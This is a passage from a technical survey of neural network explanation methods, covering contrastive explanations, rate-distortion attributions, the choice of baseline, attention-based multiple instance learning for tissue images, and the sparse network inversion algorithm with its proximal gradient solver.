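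There is no separate mask in this method. The variable is an input $\delta$ whose values may be anything from zero up to those of the actual input $x$, with zero standing for "absent". To find a pertinent positive, one minimises

$$c\cdot\max\Big\{\max_{i\ne t}F_i(\delta)-F_t(\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert\delta-\mathrm{AE}(\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

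Here $F_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, and $t$ is the class it assigned to the actual input. The first term falls until class $t$ leads every other class by the margin $\kappa$, then stays constant, so a larger lead brings no benefit. The L1 and squared penalties keep $\delta$ small. $\mathrm{AE}$ is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training data, so the last term favours realistic results.

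For a pertinent negative, $\delta$ is added to the input, and the first term rewards a change of class. Given a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

The solver is projected FISTA, an accelerated form of the proximal gradient method. If $g$ is the objective without its L1 term, the update is

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\Pi\big\{S_\beta\big(y^{(k)}-\alpha_k\nabla g(y^{(k)})\big)\big\}$$

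$$y^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big\{\delta^{(k+1)}+\tfrac{k}{k+3}\big(\delta^{(k+1)}-\delta^{(k)}\big)\Big\}$$

The algorithm takes a gradient step of size $\alpha_k$ and applies soft-thresholding, $S_\beta$, which moves each value towards zero by $\beta$ and sets to zero any that would cross it. The operation $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. The second line adds momentum by continuing a little further in the direction of the last change.

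Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. They set $\gamma$ to 100 with the autoencoder and to 0 without it. The step size started at 0.01 and shrank over 1,000 iterations. They repeated the run for nine values of $c$, starting at 0.1 and multiplying $c$ by ten whenever a run failed to reach the required class. They kept the successful result with the smallest penalties.

The two-input unit shows how the penalties interact. Suppose the input is $(1,2)$, the class is positive when the output is at least 0.5, and $c$ is large enough to enforce this. With $\beta=0.1$, the minimum of the two penalties is at $(0.81,0.38)$. Both inputs stay nonzero because the squared penalty favours spreading the evidence, and the second input reaches zero only when $\beta$ is 2 or more. However, the update as printed thresholds by $\beta$ itself, whereas a standard proximal step would threshold by $\beta$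 times the step size. At a step size of 0.01, this is equivalent to an L1 weight of 10, which would give $(1,0)$.

As with plain inversion, neither result measures how much each input contributed to the actual output. A penalty on a mask would have ranked the two inputs equally, because either is enough when the other is fully masked.

### What the experiments with pertinent positives found

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. For handwritten digits, the explanations produced without the autoencoder could be very small. For example, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to recognise a 2. Adding the autoencoder produced thicker strokes that were easier to read, but the network was no more confident in its classification.

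The second network classified a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk with 91.6% accuracy. Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 88.2% of the explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules, and 86.6% of those from LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses near the input. On 45 invoices, a gap of two percentage points is about one invoice. The experts judged whether an explanation suited the classification, and a plausible explanation can pass that test even if it is unfaithful to the network.

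The third test used brain scans from people with and without autism. The results for ten people agreed with earlier findings about which brain regions differ. But the network was right only about 61% of the time, so even a faithful explanation of it would be weak evidence about autism.

Across all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. Because the search accepts only solutions that meet these conditions, this result shows that the solver always found one. It does not show whether a smaller solution existed or whether the network had used those features in the original input.

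Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, objected that the method has many settings, that its results can be very sensitive to them, and that nothing guarantees an optimal or unique solution. They added that the L1 penalty also shrinks the values it keeps, which can leave them far from the original ones. Their remedy first finds which features can be zero, then moves the remaining ones back as close as possible to their original values without changing the class.

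They also pointed out that if the all-zero input already belongs to the class in question, the sparsest pertinent positive is empty. This always happens for some class, because the network has to classify the all-zero input as something. A cancer detector might well classify a blank image as "no cancer", so nothing needs to be present to explain a "no cancer" result. That fits the standard assumption for bags, in which only positive bags have key instances, but it would be a problem if the detector classified the blank image as "cancer".

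### The smallest set that survives random noise

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, gave the idea of a sufficient subset a probabilistic definition. Keep the features in a set $S$, replace all the others with random values, and see how far the network's score $f$ moves on average. If $y$ is the resulting random input, the distortion is

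$$D(S)=\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The task is to find the smallest $S$ whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. The name comes from data compression, where the rate is the amount of data kept and the distortion is the error in the reconstruction. A single fixed replacement can preserve the score by chance, but here the score must stay close to its original value across many replacements. A pertinent positive only has to preserve the class.

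Since nobody can try all the subsets of a real image, Macdonald and colleagues allowed each feature a relevance $s_i$ between 0 and 1. They set $y=s\odot x+(1-s)\odot n$, where $n$ is random noise, and minimised $D(s)+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$. The noise had a Gaussian distribution with a mean and variance estimated from the training images. The distortion separates into two parts:

$$D(s)=\tfrac12\big(f(x)-\mathbb E[f(y)]\big)^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}[f(y)]$$

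A set of features therefore has a high distortion if the score is right on average but swings widely as the noise changes.

Estimating these two quantities by sampling can take many runs of the network. Macdonald and colleagues approximated them with assumed density filtering, which treats the values entering each layer as Gaussian, calculates the mean and variance of the layer's output, and passes these to the next layer. The resulting formula is differentiable, and they minimised it by projected gradient descent, starting with every $s_i$ at 0.2 and resetting any that left the range from 0 to 1. The penalty weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for colour photographs, and they tuned the settings on one image from each dataset.

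To compare attributions, they started with an image of pure noise and restored the original pixels in order of their attribution scores, highest first. A good ranking should quickly bring the network's score back to its original value. They averaged the results over 50 images from each dataset, with 512 random fillings per digit and 64 per photograph. They compared their method with seven others, including gradient saliency, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation.

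On digits, distortion fell fastest with Macdonald and colleagues' method. On photographs it also fell fastest while few pixels had been restored, but other methods had lower distortion once more of the image was restored. Macdonald and colleagues expected this, because the L1 penalty gives most pixels little or no relevance and so leaves them in no useful order. Unlike a localisation test, this test measures the network's behaviour. It also measures the quantity their method minimises, which favours it over methods designed for other purposes.

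### How hard the problem is

In a companion paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) asked whether an exact solution is feasible. They considered binary inputs and outputs, and called a set of input features $\delta$-relevant if fixing those features preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$ when the others are random. Deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete for $1/2 \le \delta < 1$.

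This class combines two difficulties. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to consider, and checking even one of them exactly means counting how many fillings preserve the output. Sampling largely removes the need for exact counting if a small error in the probability is acceptable, but the search over subsets remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$. Keeping every feature already gives a set within a factor of $d$, so the best possible guarantee is barely better than keeping them all.

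Another obstacle is that adding a feature to a set can make the set less sufficient, so a search that removes features one at a time may stop too early. Suppose the output is 1 if $x_1=0$ or $x_2=1$, and take the input $(1,1)$, whose output is 1. When both features are random, the probability that the output is 1 is 3/4. Fixing $x_1=1$ lowers it to 1/2, and fixing $x_2=1$ as well raises it to 1. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this problem disappears when one averages over all inputs to find features that matter to the model in general. Efficient algorithms with guarantees then exist for a fixed dataset. For a single input, the paper proves that no bounded approximation is possible even in simple settings.

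Finding the smallest sufficient set is also intractable for general neural networks under the stricter requirement that the output stay the same whatever values the other features take. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that the problem is just as hard for a much simpler network that adds up the outputs of separate small networks, even if each of these takes only a few features. If each takes a single feature, the smallest sufficient set can be found with a number of checks proportional to the number of features.

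These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out good solutions for the images people care about. They do mean that methods that follow gradients to a local minimum, such as those of 2017 to 2019, are not guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient subset.

### What counts as absent

Even a perfect solver would need a choice of baseline first. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains why. An ordinary network expects a value for every feature, so one cannot remove a feature without retraining the network. The replacement must itself be a possible input value, so if black stands for "absent", the network cannot distinguish a missing pixel from a black one.

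*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that a black baseline biases attributions towards white pixels and neglects black ones, even when the black pixels make up the object. This does little harm for white digits on a black background. But on a stained tissue slide, where the cell nuclei are dark and the empty glass is bright, an L1 penalty towards black penalizes the nuclei lightly and the glass heavily. In tabular data, zero may be a category like any other. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) tested different baselines with four attribution methods on such data and found that the choice of baseline could change the quality of the attributions dramatically.

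Blurring a patch removes edges and texture but keeps the average colour, so if a network relies on the pink cast of one hospital's slides, the blurred patch still contains that evidence. Random noise removes the colour cast but creates images unlike any the network has seen.

One can also fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the image. Sarpong and Commey point out that this agrees with independent replacement only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. If most of a zebra is visible, the filling procedure will restore the missing stripes. The network's output then hardly changes, so the stripes get little credit, even though the network may depend on them.

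Experiments have not identified a best baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews several comparisons. In one, zero gave poor and unreliable results, and a mean image worked better. Another compared zero, two kinds of noise, blur and the most distant possible image, and found none of them optimal. Results do not always depend on the baseline, though. When Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks and applied them to 5,000 images, the class probability fell quickly whether they filled the masked region with blur, noise or a constant colour. A region is safer to report if it matters under several baselines rather than only one.

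Dhurandhar and two of the original co-authors soon revised their choice of zero as the base value. In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) called zero potentially unrealistic and asked the user to supply a base value for each feature. If the user supplied none, they used the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones. They also warned that a network may confidently assign even a blank image to a class.

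For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for the baseline, which should score near zero for the class, look like a real image and stay close to the original. For a scan with a tumour, the baseline might be the same scan with healthy tissue in place of the tumour. Such a baseline is much harder to produce than a black image, and it still depends on the network. If the network detects only a scanner mark, the nearest realistic image with a low score lacks the mark but still contains the tumour. That baseline would be the right one for explaining the network faithfully, even though a doctor would not call the image disease-free.

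Bag-level models avoid part of this problem because they accept bags of any size, so one can leave out a whole patch without replacing it. But a method that changes the pixels inside a patch still needs a baseline, and an L1 penalty on pixel values makes that baseline zero.

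## Attention as the explanation of a bag's label, from 2018

The mask methods of 2017 to 2019 explain a trained network by running a separate search for each input. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) instead builds the explanation into the network. Its model predicts a bag's label from a weighted average of the bag's instances, and the weights also serve as an attribution. Sparse network inversion starts from this model.

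### The model

For an image cut into patches $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the model works as follows:

1. A network $f$ turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, $h_k=f(x_k)$. In the experiments on tissue images, an embedding has 512 numbers.
2. A small second network gives each embedding a raw score, $e_k=w^\top\tanh(Vh_k)$. The matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ are learned weights, and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.
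3. The softmax function converts the raw scores into attention scores, which are positive and add up to 1.
4. The attention scores weight the average of the embeddings, and a classifier $g$ turns this average into the probability that the bag is positive.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$a_k=\frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(e_j)},\qquad z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_kh_k,\qquad p=g(z)$$

Training adjusts $f$, $V$, $w$ and $g$ together, using only the labels of whole bags. Ilse and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the $\tanh$ values by a second learned factor between 0 and 1, with similar results.

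### Why it beat models that score instances one by one

Many earlier models scored each patch with a classifier and took the maximum or mean of those scores as the bag's score. This gives a score for every patch directly. But the classifier is trained without patch labels, so it may be poorly trained, and its errors carry over to the bag's score. With the maximum, only the top-scoring patch affects the bag's score, so each image trains the classifier on one patch at a time. With the mean, a single cancerous patch among a hundred hardly changes the bag's score.

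Other models combined the embeddings first and classified the result. They usually predicted bag labels better, but gave no patch scores. Attention keeps this design and adds a weight for each patch. Ilse and colleagues compared the options on 100 images of colon tissue and 58 of breast tissue:

| What the model combines | Accuracy, colon | Accuracy, breast |
|---|---|---|
| Patch scores, by maximum | 0.842 | 0.614 |
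| Patch scores, by mean | 0.772 | 0.672 |
| Embeddings, by maximum | 0.824 | 0.607 |
| Embeddings, by mean | 0.860 | 0.741 |
| Embeddings, by attention | 0.904 | 0.745 |

Attention clearly beat both models that score patches, but on breast tissue its lead over a plain average of the embeddings was well within the margin of error.

The attention model's advantage was largest with little training data. In another test, each bag held about 50 handwritten digits and was positive if it contained a 9. After training on 50 bags, the attention model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.967, against 0.576 for the model that used the maximum of instance scores. After training on 500 bags, the areas were 0.995 and 0.997, respectively.

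### A free explanation

The model computes the attention scores to make its prediction, so they require no extra computation. Ilse and colleagues expected key instances to receive high scores, and described attention as a proxy for the scores of an instance classifier. Their evidence was a set of pictures, and they did not measure how often high attention fell on the key instances. In one bag of 13 digits, the model gave high attention to every 9, and on colon images the heatmaps largely matched the patches that experts had marked.

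They also noticed that the model based on the maximum of patch scores picked out only a small subset of the positive patches. Two years later, Shin and colleagues found that this model nevertheless detected key instances better than attention did on two of their three datasets.

The idea was popular anyway. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) says that many later methods build on the model because of its "by-design interpretability". According to *ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026), attention maps now serve as clinical evidence of how a model reached its result.

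The formulas already give a reason for caution. In the tissue models, the classifier $g$ is a single layer with weights $u$. Leaving out a constant, the probability is therefore

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\sum_k a_kv_k,\qquad v_k=u^\top h_k$$

The number $v_k$ is the evidence in patch $k$, positive if it points to cancer and negative if it points away. Each patch contributes $a_kv_k$, the product of its attention score and its evidence, so a patch with high attention can still count against the label. And since the attention scores must add up to 1, some patch will have the highest score even in an image with no cancer.

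### Why training favours a few instances

Under the OR rule, a model can predict a bag's label without finding every key instance. Shin and colleagues add, on the poster for their paper, that the model can even lower its loss by focusing on the few key instances that are easiest to distinguish.

Suppose an image has an obvious tumour patch with evidence 6, a subtle tumour patch with evidence 2, and two healthy patches with evidence −4 each. The loss depends on where the attention goes:

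| Attention | $s$ | $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all four patches | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| All on the subtle tumour | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Equal on the two tumours | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| All on the obvious tumour | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The loss is lowest when the subtle tumour gets no attention at all. The derivative of $s$ with respect to a raw score shows how training gets there:

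$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_k}=a_k(v_k-s)$$

In a positive bag, training raises the raw score of every patch whose evidence is above the current weighted average $s$, and lowers the rest. At first $s$ is 0, so the raw scores of both tumour patches rise. Once $s$ passes 2, training starts to lower the raw score of the subtle tumour, even though that patch is cancerous.

Two further effects work against the subtle patch. The derivative of $s$ with respect to the evidence $v_k$ is $a_k$, so a patch with little attention has little influence on what the network learns to recognise. In negative bags, training instead lowers the raw scores of patches with above-average evidence, which are the healthy patches that look most like tumour. The same weights score every patch, so subtle tumours that resemble those healthy patches lose attention too.

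Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, proved a general result of this kind for a model that applies a linear classifier to a softmax-weighted average. If the classifier is fixed and training starts in a suitable place, gradient descent makes the attention parameters grow without limit, in a direction that separates one instance in each input from all the others. In the limit, that instance gets all the attention. It only needs more evidence than its closest competitors, so it may not be the instance with the most evidence in the bag.

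The theorem describes a tendency that real training does not complete. Ilse and colleagues stopped training when the error on held-out data was lowest, and their $\tanh$ keeps the raw scores finite for any given $w$. The effect can still be strong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* that ten patches received more than 85% of the attention on three sets of tissue slides.

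### How softmax and a threshold lose a key instance

To turn attention into a yes-or-no answer for each patch, Shin and colleagues first rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the bag became 0 and the highest became 1:

$$\hat a_k=\frac{a_k-\min_j a_j}{\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j}$$

They then counted a patch as a key instance if its rescaled score passed a threshold. For each model and dataset they used the best of five thresholds: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

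Consider an image with six patches, three of them cancerous:

| Patch | Raw score | Attention | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious tumour | 4.0 | 0.735 | 1.000 |
| B, less obvious tumour | 2.5 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| C, subtle tumour | 1.5 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| D, E and F, healthy | 0 | 0.013 each | 0 |

The model ranks every tumour patch above every healthy one. Yet patch C fails all five thresholds, and patch B passes only the two lowest. This happens because the exponential in the softmax turns a difference between raw scores into a ratio. A gap of 1.5 becomes a factor of 4.5, and a gap of 2.5 becomes a factor of 12.2.

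Rescaling does not undo this, because it cancels the denominator of the softmax but leaves the exponentials. When the lowest attention weight is negligible, a threshold of 0.5 excludes any patch whose raw score is more than 0.69 below the highest, and a threshold of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 2.3. If the raw scores were rescaled instead, B would get 0.625 and C 0.375, so all three tumours would pass a threshold of 0.3.

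One could also divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, patch C's attention rises to 0.175 and passes the lowest threshold, but the healthy patches' combined share grows from 4% to 19%. Ye and colleagues prove that if the raw scores of the strong instances are spread widely enough, no single temperature can both give those instances similar attention and keep the attention on weak ones close to zero.

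A threshold can only recover key instances that the model ranks above the healthy ones. If training has pushed a subtle tumour below them, the ranking has to change. Sparse network inversion tries to change it by altering the patches and recomputing their attention.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers working on text were meanwhile debating whether attention explains a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of importance, and very different attention should lead to a different prediction. Their main model was a recurrent network that read each text in both directions, so the representation of each word could contain information from all the others.

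They first compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output when the word was removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On seven text classification datasets, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and the correlation with removal was similarly weak.

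Next, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention scores that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review, the model gave high attention to the word "waste". They found another set of scores that emphasised "was" instead and produced essentially the same output. Shuffling the attention scores at random changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. Moving the attention did change the prediction in some cases, such as records of patients with diabetes, where a few words indicate the diagnosis.

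Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative attention scores. Jain and Wallace had chosen new scores for each text separately, without using the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

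They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the model with the same attention on every word. On two sets of news texts this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01, so attention was unnecessary there and could not explain much.
- **Random seeds.** They trained the model eight times from different starting weights to see how much attention varies by chance. It was stable on one set of film reviews, but fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes.
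- **Transfer.** They gave the attention scores to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records its F1 score was 0.753 with these scores, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. It succeeded to a large extent, with F1 scores within 0.01 of the original, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On three of four datasets, the adversary's attention was much less useful to the simpler model.

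The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions, and they urged caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. They defended attention mainly as a plausible explanation that contains real information about the words.

Parts of this debate also apply to bags. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.81, in a simple model that represents each word separately. The model of Ilse and colleagues likewise represents each patch separately. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) points out that a patch's embedding and raw score don't depend on what else is in the bag.

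However, some of that agreement results from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention fixed, so in the simple model each word's gradient contains its attention score as a factor. Their removal test does not have this problem, and the correlation there was also about 0.375 higher on average for the simple model.

Alternative attention weights that give the same output are less of a problem for bags, since the OR rule makes them inevitable. If two tumour patches have the same evidence, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output, and either patch is a valid reason for the label. The equal-weights test is more worrying. Ilse and colleagues had in effect already run it by averaging the embeddings, which was almost as accurate as attention on breast tissue. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, attention on that dataset is a weak basis for any explanation.

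### A test on bags with known key instances

With text, nobody knows for certain which words should count. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, avoided this problem by building bags with known key instances. The 250 instances in each bag were all random vectors of four numbers, all handwritten digits, or all protein measurements from single breast tumour cells. They labelled some bags by the OR rule. Other bags were positive only if they contained both of two key types (AND), or exactly one of the two (XOR).

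They used the same form of attention as Ilse and colleagues. For each of the nine combinations of data and rule, they picked the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy, as someone without instance labels would have to do, and trained each one 100 times. They scored each run by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random key instance in a positive bag gets more attention than a random other instance. They called a run bad if it scored below 0.65.

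| Data | Rule | Average score | Bad runs | Bad after averaging 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | OR | 0.75 | 5.3% | 0% |
| | AND | 0.59 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| | XOR | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | OR | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% |
| | AND | 0.69 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| | XOR | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Tumour cells | OR | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% |
| | AND | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% |
| | XOR | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% |

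Under the OR rule, attention was usually informative but far from complete. A model would score 0.75 if it ranked half the key instances above all the others but did not separate the other half from the unimportant ones. Attention in a good model fit this pattern. It was flat across the unimportant instances, but among the key instances it rose steeply with distance from the class boundary, so the least distinctive of them got the least attention.

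Haab and colleagues called the bad runs silent failures because they could not be detected from accuracy. With random vectors and the OR rule, every run of the selected configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, yet in one configuration the attention scores of the best and worst runs differed by 0.74. In seven of the nine settings, the correlation between accuracy and attention quality was between −0.03 and 0.12.

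Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, show how such failures can arise. They trained small models on inputs with nine parts, only one of which determined the class. One model classified every input correctly but gave the relevant part the most attention only about 67% of the time. It had learned to attend to the background for one of the three classes, and the classifier could still recognise that class from the resulting average. They also found that a powerful classifier can succeed while attention is still almost equal on all parts, and training then does little to improve the attention. The bad models that Haab and colleagues examined likewise had nearly uniform attention over much of the data.

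These bags were easier than most tissue images because key instances were common. Under the OR rule, Haab and colleagues drew key and other instances with equal probability, so a typical positive bag had about 125 key instances. They report that the results were robust to other proportions except in extreme cases, such as when one type was very rare. A slide with a tiny tumour is such a case. The score also measures localisation accuracy, so a model that relies on ten of the 125 key instances and treats the rest like background would score only about 0.54, even if its attention accurately reflected which instances it used.

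Haab and colleagues recommended averaging attention across several models. When they averaged 20 models with different configurations, no bad results remained under the OR rule. Averaging helps when the models fail in different ways, but it cannot recover a key instance that all of them rank low.

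## The sparse network inversion algorithm of 2020

Shin and colleagues alter the image to make the trained attention model more certain of its positive prediction, with the aim of changing which patches it ranks highest. They then run the model on the altered image and use the new attention scores to identify key instances in the original.

On their conference slides, Shin and colleagues present the algorithm as classic network inversion with three changes. The search starts from the actual bag instead of a random input. The target is the label that the model predicts for the bag, because nobody knows the true label of a new image. The third change is a penalty that pulls the pixel values towards zero.

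### The objective

Let $X$ be all the pixel values in a bag, $P(X)$ the model's probability that the bag is positive, and $\hat Y$ the label it predicts for the original bag. The search minimises

$$L(X)=\ell(X)+\lambda\lVert X\rVert_1,\qquad \ell(X)=-\hat Y\log P(X)-(1-\hat Y)\log\big(1-P(X)\big)$$

The first term, $\ell$, is the negative log-likelihood, the same loss used to train the model. The second is an L1 penalty on every pixel in every patch, with weight $\lambda$. Since the search runs only when $\hat Y=1$, $\ell$ is $-\log P(X)$.

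The model computes $P$ by passing a score $s$ through an S-shaped curve, $P=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}=-(1-P)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

Brightening a pixel lowers the loss at the rate $(1-P)\,\partial s/\partial x_i$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The pixel gets brighter if the first rate is larger and fades if it is smaller. With no penalty, a pixel that has no effect on the score would keep its original value.

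When the model is already confident, the factor $1-P$ is small, so a pixel must raise the score faster to hold its brightness. The required rate is $2\lambda$ at $P=0.5$ and $500\lambda$ at $P=0.998$. In a bag that the model classifies with near certainty, even pixels that support the label may fade at first. As they fade, $P$ falls and the factor grows, until the strongest of them can hold their brightness against the penalty.

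The two-input unit from the earlier sections shows where this ends. Its output is $1/(1+e^{-(2x_1+x_2-2)})$. Suppose that both inputs must lie between 0 and 1 and that the actual input is $(1,1)$, for which the output is 0.73. The minimum of $L$ depends on the penalty weight:

| $\lambda$ | Input that minimises $L$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 1) | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0.41) | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
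| 1.2 | (0.80, 0) | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | (0, 0) | 0.12 |

The weaker input fades first, which is desirable for an attribution. But the objective does not require the output to stay positive. If a positive prediction needs an output of at least 0.5, the results in the last two rows no longer give the prediction that the search was supposed to explain. The methods of Dhurandhar and colleagues accepted only results that kept the original class, whereas sparse network inversion relies on a suitable choice of $\lambda$ to preserve it.

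### The procedure

The algorithm takes a trained attention model, a bag $X$ of $K$ patches, a step size $\eta$, a penalty weight $\lambda$, a number of updates $T$, and a threshold $c$ for deciding which patches are key instances.

1. Run the model on $X$. Set $\hat Y=1$ if $P(X)$ passes the model's decision threshold, and $\hat Y=0$ otherwise.
2. If $\hat Y=0$, stop, because a negative bag has no key instances.
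3. Set $X^0=X$.
4. For $t=0,1,\dots,T-1$:
   - Run the model on $X^t$ and backpropagate the loss to the pixels: $G=\nabla\ell(X^t)$.
   - Take a gradient step: $Z=X^t-\eta G$.
   - Apply soft-thresholding: $U=S_\tau(Z)$, which moves every value towards zero by $\tau$, stopping at zero.
   - Clip to the valid range: $X^{t+1}=\min(\max(U,0),1)$.
5. Run the model on $X^T$ and read its attention scores $a_1,\dots,a_K$.
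6. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
7. Mark patch $k$ of the original bag as a key instance if its rescaled score passes $c$.

The amount $\tau$ is normally the step size times the penalty weight, $\eta\lambda$, although the published formula differs, as explained below.

The weights stay fixed, but the model recomputes the attention scores from the current pixels at every update. The gradient therefore includes a pixel's effect on its patch's attention as well as on the patch's evidence.

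Shin and colleagues use the altered image only to get new attention scores, whereas in the mask methods of 2017 to 2019 the optimised mask was itself the attribution. To make their heatmaps, they multiply each original patch by the rescaled score of its altered version. The method therefore gives one score per patch, even though the search and the penalty operate on individual pixels.

The bag's label comes from step 1, before the search changes anything, so the method classifies whole bags with the unchanged attention model and keeps its accuracy. The search adds one forward and one backward pass for every update, whereas gradient saliency needs only one of each in total.

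### Why gradient descent seldom reaches zero

The obvious way to minimise $L$ is to add the derivative of the penalty to the gradient. This derivative is $\lambda$ for a positive pixel and $-\lambda$ for a negative one, but it doesn't exist at zero because the absolute value has a corner there.

A pixel that has no effect on the output should go to zero. If its value is 0.05, the step size is 0.1 and the penalty weight is 1, the first step subtracts 0.1, which gives −0.05. The penalty now pushes the pixel's value up, so the second step returns it to 0.05, and it alternates between the two values forever. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller, but the pixel still seldom settles at zero.

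Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, describe the general problem of making most of a model's weights exactly zero when it learns from a stream of examples. Each update adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs add up to exactly 0. Rounding small weights to zero does not solve the problem, since a weight may be small only because it has not had time to grow. If the algorithm rounds after every small step, a weight at zero stays at zero.

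Gradient descent also has trouble keeping pixels at zero. Automatic differentiation software usually takes the slope of the absolute value at zero to be 0, so the penalty doesn't affect the update of a pixel that is already at zero. Suppose a black pixel, with value 0, has a loss gradient of −0.5. Brightening it would lower the loss at a rate of 0.5 but raise the penalty at a rate of 1, so it should stay black. Because the update depends only on the loss, a step size of 0.1 moves it to 0.05 instead.

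Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, find that most simple gradient methods still work poorly with an L1 penalty. They move a value away from zero only if the size of the loss gradient exceeds the penalty weight, and by an amount proportional to the excess. In the example, the gradient of 0.5 is less than the penalty weight of 1, so the pixel stays at zero. Together with a few other adjustments, this made a standard gradient-based optimiser competitive with specialised methods.

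### The small problem behind each update

The proximal gradient method avoids the corner by approximating the loss, which has a complicated shape but an ordinary gradient, and handling the penalty exactly. The derivation here follows *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009), which Shin and colleagues cite for the method.

Let $x$ be the current image and $g=\nabla\ell(x)$ the gradient of the loss. Close to $x$, the loss at another image $u$ is roughly $\ell(x)+g^\top(u-x)$. This approximation gets worse with distance, so the method adds a cost for moving far away. The next image is the $u$ that minimises

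$$\ell(x)+g^\top(u-x)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert u-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

A small $\eta$ makes distance expensive and keeps the step short. Completing the square combines the two middle terms:

$$g^\top(u-x)+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert u-x\rVert_2^2=\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert u-(x-\eta g)\rVert_2^2-\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert g\rVert_2^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $u$, and neither does $\ell(x)$, so both can go. Write $z=x-\eta g$ for the result of an ordinary gradient step and multiply everything by $\eta$. The problem becomes

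$$\min_u\;\tfrac12\lVert u-z\rVert_2^2+\eta\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1$$

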